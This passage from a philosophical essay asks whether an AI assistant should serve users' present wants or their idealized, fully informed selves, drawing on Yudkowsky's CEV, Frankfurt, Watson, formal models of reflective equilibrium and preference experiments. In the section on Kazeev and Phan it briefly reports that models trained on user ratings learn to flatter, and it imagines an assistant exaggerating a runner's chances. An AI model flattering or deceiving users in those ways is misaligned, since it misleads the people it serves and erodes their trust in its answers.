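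Cath objects that some versions of this argument risk equivocation, because a key phrase may change meaning between premises. "Knowing what it is like" could easily do this. The scientist doesn't know exactly how red looks, but someone who has never broken a leg knows enough about it to avoid it. Helen has been exhausted before, has loved people, and may have looked after a nephew for a week. An assistant could also find parents who were in her position ten years ago and tell her how things turned out for them. The resulting forecast would be rough, but much better than none.

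Having a child would also change what Helen cares about, and a better forecast would not solve that problem. Suppose the assistant knew exactly how she would rate both lives at 50. As a mother, she would give motherhood 90 and childlessness 40. Without children, she would give childlessness 80 and motherhood 60. She would be glad of her choice either way, and the assistant would be missing no facts. It still can't simply recommend motherhood because 90 is more than 80, since the ratings come from two different versions of Helen, who may not use the numbers in the same way. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a bleaker case, in which you would regret either choice. If you marry, you will adopt such high standards for marriage that you wish you were single, and if you stay single, you will adopt lower standards and wish you were married.

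### Judging the future by present values

Yudkowsky's answer is to use the values the person has now. In a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's essay, he points out that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin was an excellent idea. He doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him heroin. The AI should predict the addict's craving accurately and then evaluate it by his current values. Those values can include caring whether his future self gets what it wants, so new desires still count, but only as much as he now thinks they should.

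This answer also removes the need for amnesia, because the AI examines a model of the possible lives from outside instead of living them. Yudkowsky admits that it mostly moves Sobel's problem to the design of the judge, which has to care about a person's future selves without taking on their cravings. He also didn't know how a judge with no experiences of its own could assign value to conscious experiences.

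The answer is convincing for heroin, since most people's present values condemn addiction, but it is less useful for Helen. Becoming a parent, like taking heroin, creates a powerful new desire that leads the person to approve of the experience. Most people distinguish the two because they already think well of a parent's love and badly of addiction. But Helen's present values are divided about this choice, so consulting them may leave her with the same question and only better forecasts.

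Always relying on a person's present values protects them from brainwashing, but it could also keep them from a real improvement in their values. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, would turn him into an egoist. Today he might call that brainwashing, but after reading it he would say the book had shown him a more compelling vision of life.

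Sobel's last objection is that an idealized self, used to a far better existence, might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. He worries that it would judge an ordinary life by how far it falls short of the idealized self's own, much as we might judge our own lives after an accident that caused severe mental damage. His objection isn't about cases where death may really be better for someone.

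Yudkowsky traces this to a known human bias. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they stand, and a loss typically hurts about 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. Suppose the idealized life is worth 100, the ordinary life 60 and death 0. Seen from 100, with losses counting double, the ordinary life scores −80 and death scores −200, so the bias alone doesn't favor death. The idealized self would prefer death only if it scored the ordinary life as a loss and death as zero. Yudkowsky proposes scoring the outcomes themselves, so that the ordinary life stays at 60, and giving the idealized self an accurate model of how the actual person reacts to things. It would then recognize that a modest promotion would delight her, even if the same promotion would bore the idealized self.

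This deals with the biased comparison, but not with an idealized self whose standards have really changed. Someone who has come to believe that only great mathematicians have lives worth living would rate Helen's life low without comparing it with anything. Judging by Helen's own values would prevent this, but then the idealized self only supplies forecasts and no longer decides what is good for her. Another commenter on the essay suggested that the idealized self would recommend raising the person to its own level, since whatever process created it could also be applied to her. An assistant can't follow that advice, because it can describe a wiser Helen but can't turn her into one.

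### Galaxy Joe

Carlsmith shows how strange a fully informed self might be. He imagines galaxy Joe, a version of himself with the best possible galaxy-sized brain. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of tiny mirror-like machines that bounce light around in enormously complicated patterns, computing something for which Carlsmith has no concept. Galaxy Joe says it is "kind of like happiness" and mentions abstract jazz, but when asked whether it is conscious, he says the closest short answer is no. He says that choosing the alternative, a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, would be a mistake of ridiculous severity.

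By assumption, Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that produced him. That gives galaxy Joe less authority than it seems to, since brainwashing would also produce agreement. Carlsmith asks whether someone deciding whether to put down their dog should consult a version of the dog with a galaxy-sized brain, and if not, why humans are different.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, proposes that, at a minimum, someone the person has good reason to trust must be able in principle to follow the reasons behind an informed self's advice, even if the person can't. Otherwise it is an imposition rather than advice. A patient who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning can rely on other surgeons who can, and has reason to trust them because their patients usually recover. Galaxy Joe could earn the same kind of trust about facts. If he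 said the puppies carried a disease, and his earlier warnings had all come true, it would be foolish to ignore him. But a record of accurate predictions can't show that patterns of light are worth more than puppies.

Shemmer also describes an informed self who converts to a religion, though everything he knows permits the conversion without requiring it. He then wants the actual person to convert too, but that could be unreasonable, because the information alone didn't produce his faith. Some of galaxy Joe's wishes may have come about in the same way.

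Carlsmith thinks that no idealized self has final authority, and that a person has to choose how far to defer to each one. He is more willing to trust a modest adviser, a ghost of himself that can go anywhere and watch anything with unlimited patience but isn't much smarter than he is. This seems the right model for an assistant, which could read thousands of parents' accounts and still explain to Helen, in words she understands, why any of them should matter to her.

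### What better information does settle

Information settles a decision when the person already knows what they want, the options differ in how well they provide it, and living with either option wouldn't much change what they want. Many everyday decisions are like this, such as which route avoids the roadworks, whether a new medicine is safe with an old one, and which phone plan is cheaper for the calls someone makes. The person's values don't have to be precise, as the traveler's case showed.

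Small matters of taste often belong here too, even when the person has never tried the thing. Sobel points out that we ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be odd to refuse their advice on the grounds that it would give us alien desires. A bad guess spoils one dinner, and the diner can say afterward that it was wrong.

More information can settle some large decisions, but not all of them. Helen may believe that having a child would end her career, not knowing that her employer has a generous policy on part-time work. If that belief was the only thing holding her back, correcting it settles the matter. She may also think she can safely wait five years, and a doctor may tell her otherwise. If she knows all this and is still torn between two lives that she would come to value differently, more facts about childcare probably won't decide it for her. The assistant should tell her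 so, because otherwise she may keep researching until she is too old to have a child.

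## Should an assistant serve the person you are or the person you wish to be?

More facts may not help Helen choose between two lives, but a change in her own character might. Suppose she thinks a fear of being tied down is mostly what holds her back, and she wishes she were less afraid. Under the third clause of Yudkowsky's formula, "were more the people we wished we were", an assistant would work out what she would choose if she were less afraid. The clause can settle questions that information leaves open, but only by giving some of her desires priority over others.

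### Why Fred's hatred doesn't count

Yudkowsky leaves the killing of Steve out of Fred's volition because Fred wishes to hate nobody and would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. Fred's wish is mixed up with a myth, since he expects to become a "celestial being of pure energy", but the imagined AI predicts that the wish will keep growing after he stops believing the myth.

The horror proves little on its own. If parents came to love their children less, they might look back in dismay at the sleep and money they gave up, but that wouldn't show that they don't really want to look after their children now. And if the AI had weakened Fred's scruples instead of his hatred, the resulting Fred would kill Steve and be embarrassed that he had ever hesitated. The justification for reducing the hatred instead of the scruples is that Fred himself wants the hatred gone, so the argument depends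 on giving that wish special authority.

Yudkowsky suggests that if people could routinely edit their own characters, we would see Fred's regret after the edit as much like his regret on opening the empty box. But everyone agrees that looking inside a box improves a guess about what it contains, while an edit may or may not improve Fred, depending on what he changes.

Yudkowsky adds that he would refuse to kill Steve even if doing so counted as helping Fred, because helping people doesn't require him to act against his own ethics. An assistant can refuse on the same grounds without a theory of Fred's volition. The theory matters more for requests that mainly affect the user.

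### Frankfurt's addicts

The best-known account of wishes like Fred's comes from Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. He imagines two men with the same addiction, both of whom always give in. One, the unwilling addict, hates the addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist it. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he wants to act on the desire to abstain. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. The unwilling addict can say that the craving moves him against his will, because he has identified with his desire to abstain and made it "more truly his own".

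Some desires about desires are different. Frankfurt describes a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. He has no wish to take the drug, and might lock it away before the experiment. A helper who heard him say "I wish I craved it" and fetched him some would have misunderstood him completely. Frankfurt therefore uses a separate term, "second-order volition", for wanting a desire to govern what one actually does. (This is narrower than volition in Yudkowsky's sense.)

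Frankfurt was writing about free will, which he thinks people have when they are free to be moved by the desires they want to be moved by. He says in a footnote that people can form second-order volitions capriciously and irresponsibly, and he didn't claim that these volitions are wise.

### One more desire

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why a desire about a craving should count for more than the craving itself. Since it is also a desire, adding it to the conflict seems only "to increase the number of contenders". An addict could be as indifferent to his second-order desires as the wanton is to his cravings, and a third-order desire would raise the same question again. Carlsmith makes this objection about Harriet, who wants her colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. He asks why the second desire should take priority just because it is about the first.

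The problem is easy to miss in Harriet's case because most people think better of her wish than of her spite. But a debt collector might pity the families he visits and wish he didn't, because the pity costs him commissions. If an assistant always favored second-order desires, it would serve a version of him without pity. If it favored the strongest desire instead, it would fail the unwilling addict, whose craving is stronger than anything else he wants.

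Frankfurt foresaw the regress. He says that someone who identifies decisively with a desire has decided that no further questions about it remain. Watson replies that this either stops the regress arbitrarily or shows that the commitment matters rather than the order of the desire. People can commit themselves directly to a course of action, and usually do. A man who gives up smoking when his daughter is born is probably thinking about her lungs, and he wants to be rid of the craving because he has already decided to quit.

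Watson instead distinguishes valuing something from desiring it. A mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath sees no reason at all to do it, so the urge should get no weight in a calculation of what she wants. On Watson's account, people's values are the principles and ends that they would say, when calm and not deceiving themselves, make up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Fred's wish to be rid of his hatred then matters because it fits his judgment that hatred is no reason to kill. This suggests that an assistant should ask users what they think is worth doing, and why, before it asks what they wish they wanted.

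Watson partly answers Carlsmith's question about why calm judgments should count for more. Some desires affect people's judgment only while they last, so someone thinks a thing worth having while craving it but disagrees before and after. The judgment made during the craving conflicts with what the same person thinks nearly all the rest of the time. Watson also argues that people can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of their other values, and that nobody can step back from all of them at once and still have a point of view.

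A person's values may still be bad. If the debt collector calmly defends ruthlessness as part of a successful life, then on Watson's account ruthlessness is one of his values. We shouldn't expect a theory of his volition to protect the families, so an assistant needs other reasons to refuse to help him bully them.

### Illness, family pressure and pretense

A user with anorexia feels hungry, wishes she didn't, and asks her assistant to help her become thinner. She wants to be rid of her hunger just as the unwilling addict wants to be rid of a craving, so a rule that favored second-order desires would count starving as part of her volition. The assistant can try to correct any false beliefs she may have, such as that she is overweight or that her heart is in no danger, but she may know the risks and still want to be thinner.

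Watson compares judgments distorted by desire with judgments made under the influence of alcohol, which suggests looking at what she valued before she became ill. But if she has been ill since she was 13, she may never have had a healthy adult view of her weight. The assistant would have to rely on other things she values, such as finishing her degree and seeing her niece grow up, and assume that the illness distorts her judgment about her body. Most people would accept that, but her behavior can't prove it. The assistant can refuse to plan the diet without settling what she really wants, just as it could refuse to help Fred.

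Suppose a medical student says she wishes she were more devoted to medicine. Her parents chose the career when she was six, and they still read her messages and control her money. Watson discusses attitudes that rest only on upbringing, such as an aversion to divorce in someone who sees no justification for staying married. These attitudes resemble values because people express them in moral language and feel guilty when they act against them. But if the only reason the student can give for staying in medicine is that leaving would make her feel guilty, by Watson's test she doesn't value it.

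A bad origin alone doesn't disqualify an ideal, because outside influences shape everyone's values. Carlsmith points out that we would have become attached to a different hometown or family if we had been raised differently, and we don't usually think this makes our attachments false. A better test is whether the student would keep her ideal after examining how she acquired it, if she could give it up without punishment. She might, and wanting to please her parents may be one of her own values too. An assistant that decided her "real self" wanted to be a painter would be making a claim that political philosophers have long associated with coercion.

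The last user has said for ten years that he wants to write a novel, and he has written nothing. According to Watson, a person who never feels inclined to act on a supposed value, in appropriate circumstances, doesn't really hold it. The circumstances matter, because a man with two jobs and a baby may not have had a fair chance to write. Watson's condition also requires only an inclination to act, not success. Frankfurt's unwilling addict fails every time, but his desire to quit is sincere.

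On Frankfurt's distinction, someone who wants the desire to write to govern what he does must already want to write, at least a little, while someone who merely wants to have the desire, like the doctor, need not. The assistant could offer to keep the man's Saturday mornings free and see whether he sits down to write, or is at least annoyed with himself when he doesn't. If he does neither after many free Saturdays, he probably just likes thinking of himself as a writer. That is a real desire too, but he would get more from talking about novels than from a writing schedule.

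Behavior can therefore show that someone doesn't really hold an ideal they profess, but it is poor evidence about whether an ideal is healthy or freely held. The student may study 14 hours a day, and the user with anorexia may pursue thinness persistently. Calendars and purchase records contain little information about why they value the ideal, so the assistant would have to ask them what they think is good about it, and whether they still think so in different moods and away from the people who taught it to them.

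### An experiment with ideal preferences

People often have ideals about smaller things, such as what to read. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested whether a system could serve these ideals and whether people would be glad if it did. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. For each article, people rated on a 100-point scale how much they "actually" wanted to read it and how much they would "ideally" want to. They also rated how likely they were to read it now or save it for later. The researchers then trained models to predict the actual and ideal ratings for 10 of the articles from the read-now and save-for-later answers for the other 42.

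In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 articles and received one recommendation from the remaining 10. The system chose the article it predicted they would actually want most, the one it predicted they would ideally want most, or one at random. Both kinds of tailored recommendation beat random ones on every measure. The main comparison covered the 2,504 participants in the two tailored groups for whom the actual and ideal choices differed. Recommendations based on ideals were more likely to be personal finance tips, for example, while those based on actual wants were more likely to be about a paternity scandal.

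| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People got more enjoyment from the articles they actually wanted, but felt better off after reading the ones they ideally wanted. The differences were modest but consistent, and 10 of the team's 11 advance predictions were correct. The team had also predicted that people given what they actually wanted would be more likely to say they would read similar articles in future, but they were not.

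The experiment measured reactions to a single article, immediately after reading. The team had picked the 10 articles partly because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed so much. Everyone had to read the recommended article, even though 60% of those offered one that fit their ideals had said they would rather have a random article from the set. The benefits didn't depend significantly on that choice, but in ordinary use many of those people would have skipped the article and got nothing from it.

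The test was also an easy one for recommendations based on ideals, because the team ran it on the same people who had supplied the training data. Where the two choices differed, the one based on ideals scored 14.8 points higher on ideal preference and only 4.4 points lower on actual preference. Participants probably gave up little of what they wanted for a large gain in what they wished they wanted. The results might be different when the ideal choice is much less appealing, such as a lecture on pensions in place of a favorite comedy.

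The experiment also didn't show whether these ideals were people's own. Someone might say they would ideally read about personal finance because they think respectable people do, and feel better off afterward for the same reason. The medical student could give similar answers about a textbook.

More recent work has tested feeds for longer but has not answered this question. In an experiment described by Northwestern University (2026), 2,000 American users of the social network Bluesky spent eight weeks with one of three feeds. Diversifying the feeds reduced users' exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable, but the experiment did not compare their actual and ideal preferences. A study of Twitter, summarized in CloudResearch's *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, found that ranking posts by users' stated preferences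 may reinforce echo chambers. Someone can wish to be well informed and still say in a survey that they don't want to see posts from the other party, so asking people which posts they want is a poor way to learn what kind of reader they want to be.

### Aspirations or present wants?

In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue against training AI to match people's combined preferences. People say they want accurate and honest AI, but when they rate individual answers they tend to reward agreement, so models trained on those ratings learn to flatter them. Kazeev and Phan propose that AI should aim to be competent while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Above this minimum, it should adapt to people's differing values, such as how much weight they give family when choosing a career.

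A user who asks for honest comments on a business plan but gives a thumbs-down to every criticism has expressed two conflicting preferences. The request is the better guide, because a flattering answer won't help the business.

But the proposal gives less support to serving a user's ideal self than its subtitle suggests. Kazeev and Phan base the minimum on standards outside the user, such as whether a statement is true, so a user who sincerely aspired to hear comforting falsehoods still wouldn't get them. Gossip and political reporting can both meet the minimum, as can medicine and painting. In such cases Kazeev and Phan leave the goal to the user, but they don't say whether the user's ideals or present wants should set it.

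Kazeev and Phan do restrict how an assistant may pursue an ideal. Suppose a runner wants to become someone who finishes marathons, and would train harder if the assistant exaggerated her chances. An assistant trained only on outcomes could learn to exaggerate, and the runner's idealized self might even approve. Kazeev and Phan would forbid the lie however well it worked, and they object to CEV partly because an idealized humanity might permit such lies. This restriction seems especially important for an assistant that tries to improve its user, because a small deception would often help.

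An assistant also has good reason to serve people as they are. Enjoyment matters, and Khambatta's participants got more of it from the articles they actually wanted. Watson argues that people value eating partly because they enjoy it, and would feel they had lost something if tasteless capsules nourished them and took away their hunger. An assistant that treated every appetite as an obstacle to a better self would misunderstand what most people value. It would also have weaker evidence, since users show what they want now every day but may only occasionally mention who they hope to become.

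As a precaution, Yudkowsky gives distant wishes more weight as reasons against an action than as reasons for one. He imagines that our far-future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That gives us good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have, but little reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now. Similarly, if a user wants to become more patient, an assistant has good reason to ask before sending an angry email for her, but much less reason to book her a week at a silent retreat.

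For everyday choices, users can often set the balance themselves. Khambatta and colleagues suggest letting people choose how often a system recommends each kind of content. Someone who wishes they read more serious news rarely wants to read only that. They could ask for long political reports on weekday mornings and celebrity gossip on Friday nights. The assistant would then not have to guess what mix they would ideally want.

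## Would one person's reflection settle on one answer?

Omar, who is 34, has a job offer abroad that would take him away from his parents and his sister's children. His decision would be harder to undo than telling his assistant how much gossip to mix in with the news, which he could change next week. The assistant could predict what he would decide if he had all the relevant facts and months to think. But if it made the prediction ten times, varying his starting mood and the arguments he came across, it might get several different answers.

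People who say that reflection "converges" can mean any of four things:

- **It ends.** At some point Omar stops changing his mind.
- **The end is stable.** One more argument or a night's sleep wouldn't start him changing it again.
- **The end is unique.** Whatever course his reflection took, he would arrive at the same views.
- **All the ends agree on the decision at hand.** His final views might differ in many ways, but not about what to do now.

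Omar could stop thinking because he is tired, and start again on Monday. His views could also be stable in more than one place, as a ball dropped on hilly ground can come to rest in any of several valleys. If his reflection could end in only one place, that would settle every question his final views cover, but an assistant rarely needs that much. Suppose six of the ten predicted Omars take the job abroad and four stay. The same week, a car dealer offers him a loan at 19% interest, and nine of the ten turn it down. Those who go mostly want their money for the move, and those who stay want a deposit on a house near his parents. The assistant can warn him about the loan without knowing whether he would take the job.

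Ten predictions are not many. If the assistant ran thousands, the share rejecting the loan might be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. All ten could also be wrong in the same way if they rest on the same mistake about Omar.

### A model of one person reflecting

Reflective equilibrium is the state in which a person's judgments and principles fit together. Rawls didn't give exact rules for reaching it, but Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, wrote rules that a computer can follow. Their model represents a topic as a fixed list of sentences with logical links between them. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept. A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the list that serve as principles.

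The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three quantities. *Account* measures how well the theory matches the commitments. It falls when the theory contradicts a commitment, fails to imply one, or implies something the person doesn't accept. *Systematicity* is high when a few principles imply many sentences. *Faithfulness* measures how much of what the person believed at the start has survived. The total score is a weighted sum:

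Z = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness

The three weights add up to 1. The person starts with some commitments and looks for the theory that scores highest with them. They then look for the commitments that score highest with that theory, and repeat the two steps until neither changes anything. The process always ends, because no step lowers the score and there are only finitely many combinations.

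One of Beisbart and colleagues' examples uses letters in place of actual commitments, but it fits Omar well. Say he starts out committed to helping with his sister's children, living near his parents, staying out of debt, accepting every promotion, and continuing to study for his next qualification. He considers two principles. "Family first" implies helping his sister, living near his parents and staying out of debt, but it rules out accepting every promotion. "Career first" implies staying out of debt, accepting every promotion and studying, but it rules out a commitment to living near his parents, so he can't hold both principles.

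With weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10, his reflection could go like this:

1. He adopts "career first", and adds helping his sister as a separate principle because "career first" doesn't cover it.
2. He adjusts his commitments to match, and gives up living near his parents.
3. He drops the separate principle about his sister, because a theory with one principle is more systematic.
4. He drops the commitment to help her, because his theory no longer implies it.

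After that nothing changes. But at the first step, "family first" plus a separate principle about studying would have scored equally well, and the model breaks such ties at random. If the tie goes the other way, Omar ends up living near his parents and turning down some promotions. So the same person, with the same starting views and way of weighing them, can reach two different ends, and neither is better by his own standards. He stays out of debt in both, so he would refuse the dealer's loan either way.

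The fourth step is odd because "career first" doesn't forbid Omar from helping his sister. He abandons her only to make his principles tidier. Many people would rather accept untidy principles. The model can represent them by giving faithfulness more weight, but Beisbart and colleagues leave open how to choose the weights and whether they should depend on the topic or the person.

### How often different reflections agree

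In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) ran the model on 13,000 randomly generated topics of seven sentences each to find out how common such ties are. Each topic had two random sets of starting commitments, for 26,000 starting points in all. Wherever there was a tie, the program followed every branch. About half of the starting points (13,621) led to at least one full equilibrium, a state with the highest possible score in which the theory implies all of the commitments and nothing else. Of these, 77% (10,440) led to exactly one full equilibrium, while the other 23% could lead to different ones.

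Changing the starting views made a much bigger difference. For 2,444 topics, each of the two starting points led to a single full equilibrium, but the two equilibria were the same for only 648 of these topics, or 27%. Freivogel thinks of the two starting points as two people, but they could also be one person on two different days. For one person, 27% is probably too low, since random starting points differ far more than Omar's views do between Monday and Saturday. More similar starting points tended to lead to more similar end points.

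Reflection also brought views closer without making them identical. The share of pairs that were compatible, meaning that someone could hold both sets of commitments without contradiction, rose from 7% to 31%. However, 17% of the pairs that began compatible ended up incompatible.

Freivogel's last test comes closest to showing whether the ends agree on a particular decision. On 30 topics, the program tried every possible set of starting commitments. A typical topic had 870 sets that reached a full equilibrium, but they led to only 22 different ends. Across all the starting points, every sentence was part of some ends while its negation was part of others, so no decision held from every starting point. But the possible ends from a single starting point disagreed about every sentence on the list in only 8 of 30,879 cases.

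Much of this agreement comes from the preference for tidy theories. Paired starting points led to the same end 34% of the time when Freivogel gave systematicity a weight of 0.55, but 15% of the time when its weight was 0.10 and faithfulness counted for much more. An assistant that assumes Omar strongly prefers simple principles would therefore find more convergence than his actual reflection would show.

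The 77% is not an estimate for real people. Freivogel points out that a realistic topic can easily involve more than a hundred sentences, with many more chances for ties. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested four versions of the model but could draw no general conclusion about how well any version performs, because the results depended so heavily on the number of sentences and the weights.

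The results of another model are less hopeful. In Beisbart's model a person can survey the whole topic at once, but people usually meet cases one at a time. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) describes each case by five yes-or-no features. If Omar is deciding when to lend money to relatives, the features might be whether it is an emergency, whether he can afford it, whether the relative has repaid him before, whether he approves of the purpose, and whether the relative is close to him. His rule consists of an ideal case and a tolerance for differences from it. He might lend whenever a request differs from the ideal one in at most one feature.

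When the rule conflicts with a simulated person's intuition about a case, the person can ignore the intuition, change the model case, change the tolerance, or put the case aside for later. Baumgaertner and Lassiter set up the process so that everyone reaches an equilibrium. They ran it with ten simulated people at a time. Unless the ten had a lot in common, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average.

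Starting with the same rule helped, but the ten still tended to diverge, especially if they had intuitions about many cases, because each conflict was another chance to revise the rule differently. They did well at reaching a shared equilibrium only when they also had the same habits for resolving conflicts, ranked features the same way, had intuitions about the same proportion of cases, and considered the cases in the same order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely to share all of this.

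Ten simulations of Omar, however, could easily share all of it. If an assistant starts each one from the same summary of his life and asks the same language model the same questions in the same order, they may agree because of the setup rather than anything about Omar. Agreement is better evidence when the assistant has varied the parts of the setup that could have caused it. Nine rejections of the loan would be more convincing if the assistant had started some runs from Omar's own account of the car's advantages.

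Both models leave out much of what happens when people think. Beisbart and colleagues treat all commitments as equally strong, although Omar may be far surer that he should help his sister than that he should take every promotion. They say that adding different strengths would be straightforward. Baumgaertner and Lassiter don't let their simulated people reopen a case after deciding it. The simulated people in both studies also never talk to one another, whereas real people often reconsider when they learn that someone thoughtful has reached the opposite view.

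"Stable" also has a narrow meaning in these models. In Beisbart's model, Omar's views are stable as long as he keeps reconsidering the same list of sentences. A new friend, an illness or six months in another country could add sentences he had never thought about.

### When people see their own contradictions

The models assume that people who notice a contradiction will want to remove it. Economists have tested this with choices between lotteries, often using a puzzle that Maurice Allais published in 1953. In a classic version, someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets, and there are four possible lotteries:

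| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

People choose between A and B, and then between C and D. Many choose A, because it makes them a millionaire for certain, and then D, because they will probably win nothing and might as well try for the larger prize. But A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B the same as D. According to the sure-thing principle, people should ignore outcomes that are the same whatever they choose, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

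In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for the choices they hadn't made and then asked them to choose again. Breaking the principle remained the most common pattern. Their study was small and its prizes were imaginary, but *Who accepts Savage’s axiom now?*, a recent repeat with 147 people and real incentives, also found that violations persisted after the arguments.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used a different method and got a different result. They asked people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, and gave them an incentive to answer carefully. The participants then chose between lotteries. If a choice broke a rule the participant had endorsed, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let the participant reconsider. In the 2019 version of the paper, they reported that a majority wanted to follow the rules and revised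 their choices to fit them. They concluded that most of the violations were mistakes. Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball also found that people followed the principles of rational choice more closely after a chance to revise.

The difference may come from what people did just before they reconsidered. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), Nielsen and Rehbeck introduced the rules in the abstract, asked for endorsement, and then let people revise either the rule or the choice. Being able to revise either one makes this close to reflective equilibrium. But a person who has just endorsed a rule may keep to it to avoid looking inconsistent. Someone who first meets the rule as a criticism of a choice they have already made may be more inclined to defend the choice.

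Practice removes some contradictions more easily than others. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports an experiment in which people chose from 15 menus in each of four rounds. One rule it tested was, roughly, that someone who picks one option over another from one menu shouldn't do the reverse in a different menu. The share of people who broke this rule fell by 22 percentage points between the first round and the last. The share who broke the independence axiom, a close relative of the sure-thing principle, fell by only 4 points, which could be due to chance. Many of the reversals were probably slips, while the violations of independence may reflect something people care about, such as certainty.

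These experiments are good evidence that many people want to be consistent, at least about rules they have endorsed, but much weaker evidence that one person's reflection would settle on one answer. Someone who chose A and D can become consistent by making the cautious change, from D to C, or the bold one, from A to B. If half the participants made each change, everyone would be consistent, but the two halves would disagree about both choices. To learn whether one person's reflection settles on one answer, researchers would have to repeat the process with the same person from different starting points and see whether they made the same change each time. The choices would also need to resemble Omar's more than a lottery does.

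Some people may have no preference to recover. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) discusses an experiment in which 56 of 144 people chose to leave the outcome partly to chance in more than half of the 79 menus they saw. It also cites work by Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti, who found that many people's preferences were incomplete, meaning that they neither preferred one of some pairs of options nor considered the two equally good. Their choices were less consistent when they had to pick something. An assistant that demanded a yes or a no from every simulated Omar could produce the same kind of inconsistency, so it should let some of them say they have no view.

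### Too many voices

Even if each course of reflection ended in a definite view, Omar would still have many idealized selves. Sobel calls this the problem of "too many voices". A person's outlook changes over a lifetime, so the fully informed Omar at 34 may give different advice from the fully informed Omar at 60. Muehlhauser and Williamson explain that the obvious responses all have problems. Picking one age as the authority looks arbitrary, combining the advice requires a way to weigh each version's advice, and the claim that all the versions would agree needs an argument.

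One person's reflection could lead to very different answers. In an example from recent philosophy, a woman called Greenie wants health, happiness, interesting work, close relationships and, above all, to protect the environment. With full information and flawless reasoning, she might become a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or an investment banker who finances green technology. These lives could all satisfy her wishes about equally well, and so could an eco-terrorist's, if she found it exciting and meaningful and loved her fellow terrorists. Thinking it through could lead Greenie to become either the conservationist or the terrorist. Yet the conservationist would be horrified by the terrorist's violence, and the terrorist would despise the conservationist's comfortable life and small achievements.

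Picking the ideal self most like Greenie as she is now would require someone to decide whether to measure likeness by the number of wishes she keeps, by their strength or by how long she has held them, and several selves might still tie. Letting the present Greenie choose among them would give the final say to the person whose mistakes the extrapolation was supposed to correct.

The terrorist is the least convincing part of the example. If Greenie now believes that hurting people is wrong, a procedure that respects her commitments would have to account for her giving that one up. Even without the terrorist, four respectable lives remain, and no fact determines which she should choose. This doesn't matter for many smaller decisions. For example, all four future selves would probably want her to finish her degree.

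Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues argue in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) that much work on AI alignment rests on an unstated "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that rational agents with enough time and information, and free from bias and coercion, would all reach the same conclusions. They consider the axiom optional and doubtful because many disagreements seem to persist despite education, information and time to think. They say CEV makes this mistake by treating people's inconsistencies as noise to filter out to reach something truer.

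Their argument is about societies, but part of it applies to one person. Omar is blunt with his colleagues and deferential with his parents. An extrapolation that looked for his one true attitude to authority might dismiss one of these as a bias, when he may think that different places call for different manners. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) build on the same design principles in *Positive Alignment*. They also allow that a good life may take different forms in different contexts, and say that AI systems shouldn't impose one idealized picture of it.

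The analogy doesn't fit the decision about the job. Two communities with different values can live side by side under shared laws, but Omar can't both go and stay. He can adapt his manners to the setting, but he has to make some choices for his whole life at once. Leibo and colleagues also refuse to assume that views will converge on any kind of question, including those we would ordinarily call factual. That seems too strong for the loan, because its interest is the same whatever community Omar belongs to. They do accept that better information can resolve some disagreements.

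Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't need the full axiom either. Under his formula, the AI acts where extrapolation "converges rather than diverges", a condition he wouldn't need if he expected it to converge everywhere. The objection is more damaging to the view that every remaining disagreement among a person's idealized selves is a sign that they haven't thought for long enough.

### A parliament of selves

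Muehlhauser and Williamson answer Sobel by proposing a parliament made up of versions of one person, an idea they adapt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions, starting from different ages and developing along different paths, and appoint some as members. The members would vote on what the person should do, and could trade with one another. Muehlhauser and Williamson say they would know more about their own values if they could see how their parliaments voted.

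Commenting on the essay, Yudkowsky called the parliament the best model so far for dealing with a spread of possible selves. He thought the only limit on the number of voices was how many the available hardware could model. The parliament appealed to him because a programmer could begin to build one.

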